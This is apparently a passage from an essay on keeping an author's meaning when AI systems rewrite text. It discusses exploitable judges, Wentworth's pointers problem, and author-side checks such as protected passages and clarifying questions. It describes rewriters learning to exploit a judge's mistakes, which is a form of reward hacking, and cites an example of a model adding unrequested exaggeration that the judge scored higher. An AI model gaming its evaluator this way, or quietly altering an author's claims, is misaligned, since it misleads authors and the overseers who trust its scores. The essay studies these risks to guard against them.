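In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 weakened this worry. An AI might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, so people couldn't use its understanding. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett considers its judgments of good and bad outcomes nearly as reliable as an average person's. People could therefore use such a model as the function that nobody managed to write by hand. He also points out that language models usually do what a user means rather than what the words literally require. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

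In rewriting, the judge's verdict would replace the test M(y) = M(x), so nobody would have to define meaning first. Grice and Strawson argued that people can use "synonymous" consistently without a strict definition, and a model that has learned from people's writing might do the same.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. One reason caring may be harder is that training corrects false beliefs, since they lead to failed predictions, but a system with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal. Barnett answers that MIRI used to describe both parts as hard, and that progress on one of them should matter. He quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

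Models can often compare two texts well, which is real progress on specifying the rewriter's task. But Claude-haiku swapped a student's perks and cons during a grammar edit, although a model of its kind could very probably have explained the difference between the two sentences if asked. It may not have compared them while writing, which would explain the error without a theory of what the model cares about. If so, a second pass in which a model compares the draft with the rewrite would catch many such errors.

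The other reply is that optimisation can exploit even an accurate judge. Suppose a judge approves every faithful rewrite and wrongly approves only 2% of exaggerated ones. A rewriter produces 100 versions, half of them exaggerated, and submits the approved version that readers like best. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one exaggeration is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the rewriter will then submit one because readers prefer exaggerations. With ten versions, the chance is about 10%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but a rewriter that tries more versions finds more of its mistakes. Training can do worse than this, because the rewriter learns which kinds of exaggeration the judge approves.

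Barnett has argued that a usable function makes the AI's task simpler, since the AI has to care only about that function's output and not about all of human values. If the function is a judge with exploitable mistakes, this simplicity is also dangerous, because a rewriter trained on the judge's verdicts learns to get favourable ones.

The judge in *Dr Genré* shows two weaknesses that training could exploit. In one example, a user asks for a more enthusiastic email about a successful project. The reinforcement-learning model's version adds "We are truly unstoppable" and ends with "Celebrate with me!", neither of which the user requested. The judge gave it 0.9 and the plainer version 0.7, partly because of the added call to celebrate. The order of the emails also seems to have affected the scores. In both orders, the judge preferred the reinforcement-learning model's email to the one from the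 model trained only on examples. Its average confidence was 0.435 for the preferred email and 0.097 for the other when the preferred email came second, but 0.258 and 0.206 when it came first.

A builder can make a judge harder to exploit by asking it narrower questions instead of asking for one overall verdict. For example, the builder could adapt Wei and colleagues' penalty for dishonest persuasion, using the source text in place of their fixed list of evidence. The judge would list each claim that the rewrite adds, drops or strengthens, and the builder would penalise those changes. This should catch the invented silicone in a sales pitch. It would help less with "not until", where people disagree about what the source claims.

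Using one judge for training and another for the final test also helps, as in Dr Genré. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other's fall, the rewriter has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the training judge. Two judge models that learned from similar data may share a weakness, so people still need to check a sample of the rewrites.

### The author's own model of the world

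The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that what people value depends on variables in their own models of the world. For example, a person who wants her friends to be happy has a concept of happiness that she can't measure directly and may not be able to define. Even a capable AI that wants to help has to find out what, in its own model or in the world, corresponds to that concept. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

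An author's meaning is a variable of this kind. Suppose a café owner writes, "The new prices should suit our regulars." By "regulars" she means about a dozen pensioners who come in on weekday mornings. A rewriter changes the word to "loyal customers", and readers think of the people with loyalty cards, who mostly come at weekends. A judge that compares the two sentences could reasonably find them equivalent, because most people would use either phrase for customers who come often. Barnett's standard of an average person's judgment doesn't settle whether the rewrite kept her meaning, because the average person doesn't know whom she meant.

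Let z be what the author has in mind. The system has the text x and perhaps some context, such as earlier emails, so at best it can estimate P(z | x, context), the probability of each possible meaning given that evidence. A more capable model will make better estimates, but if the evidence fits two meanings equally well, no model can determine which one the author meant.

The author's model may also be wrong. If she writes about "the compromise we reached on Monday" and her colleagues think they reached none, her phrase refers to nothing they would recognise. A rewriter that knows this could correct the email, as Dr Genré does in its fact-correction task, but if it has to keep the contents, it should leave the claim in place and tell her about the problem.

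### The author as judge

Only the author has direct access to what she meant, so it makes sense to let her decide whether a rewrite kept it. She can do this without a definition of M, but she has to notice the changes that matter.

A program can highlight every word that a rewriter has changed, which works well for small edits. RLDE records each deletion and replacement, so a learner could see at once that "extremely bad" had become "poor". When a model replaces most of the words, as the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study often did, nearly the whole page is highlighted, and the author may as well read both versions in full. A list of changed claims, such as "removes 'perhaps'" or "adds blame", would be more helpful. But a model has to produce that list, and an author who relies on it will miss whatever the model missed.

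It is still unknown how often authors notice that a rewrite has changed their meaning, because recent experiments mostly didn't ask authors to check. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nobody review the rewritten posts. Abdulhai and colleagues asked people about satisfaction and voice, which doesn't show how often claims changed. Wu and colleagues used annotators who hadn't written the texts. These annotators often disagreed about which scientific claims had changed, even though they were probably paying closer attention than someone who wants to send an email.

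An experiment could measure this by asking authors in advance what their drafts claim, then inserting known changes into the rewrites, such as a reversed reason, a deleted hedge or a slightly stronger claim. Researchers would count how many changes of each kind the authors caught, with and without highlighting. Asking in advance matters because writing suggestions can shift people's opinions, as the experiment in *Science Advances* found. Authors asked only after reading a rewrite may compare it with a view it has already influenced.

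*Protected passages.* An author can mark words that the rewriter must copy exactly, as the court committees did with their sacred phrases. Names, dates, amounts and quotations are obvious candidates. A program can check this perfectly, which is rare in this field. But the copied words can still end up in different roles. If the student had protected "perks" and "cons", a rewriter could still have swapped them. Protecting the whole clause would prevent this, but it would also leave the clause's style unchanged.

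*Clarifying questions.* A rewriter that can't tell which of two meanings an author intended can guess, keep the original wording, or ask. Suppose a question takes one minute of the author's time and a wrong guess takes twenty. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. "Has the committee approved the budget yet?" would reveal the secretary's mistake in the first section. However, the rewriter has to suspect a problem before it can ask, and the secretary's sentence looks normal. Keeping the original wording takes less of the author's time than a question, and it would have been enough for "regulars".

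If an author undoes a change, a system can learn to avoid similar changes. Over time it could learn that she writes "perhaps" on purpose, or that she wants "regulars" left alone. A reverted edit doesn't show whether she disliked the style or the meaning, so the system should sometimes ask.

An edit an author leaves in place is harder to interpret than one she undoes, because she may have approved it or may have missed it. Suppose authors undo 90% of reversed claims but only 10% of slightly strengthened ones, because they overlook the rest. A system that counts every surviving edit as approved will learn to avoid reversals but keep strengthening claims. To correct for this, a builder could occasionally show an author both versions of a sentence whose edit she left in place and ask which one says what she meant.
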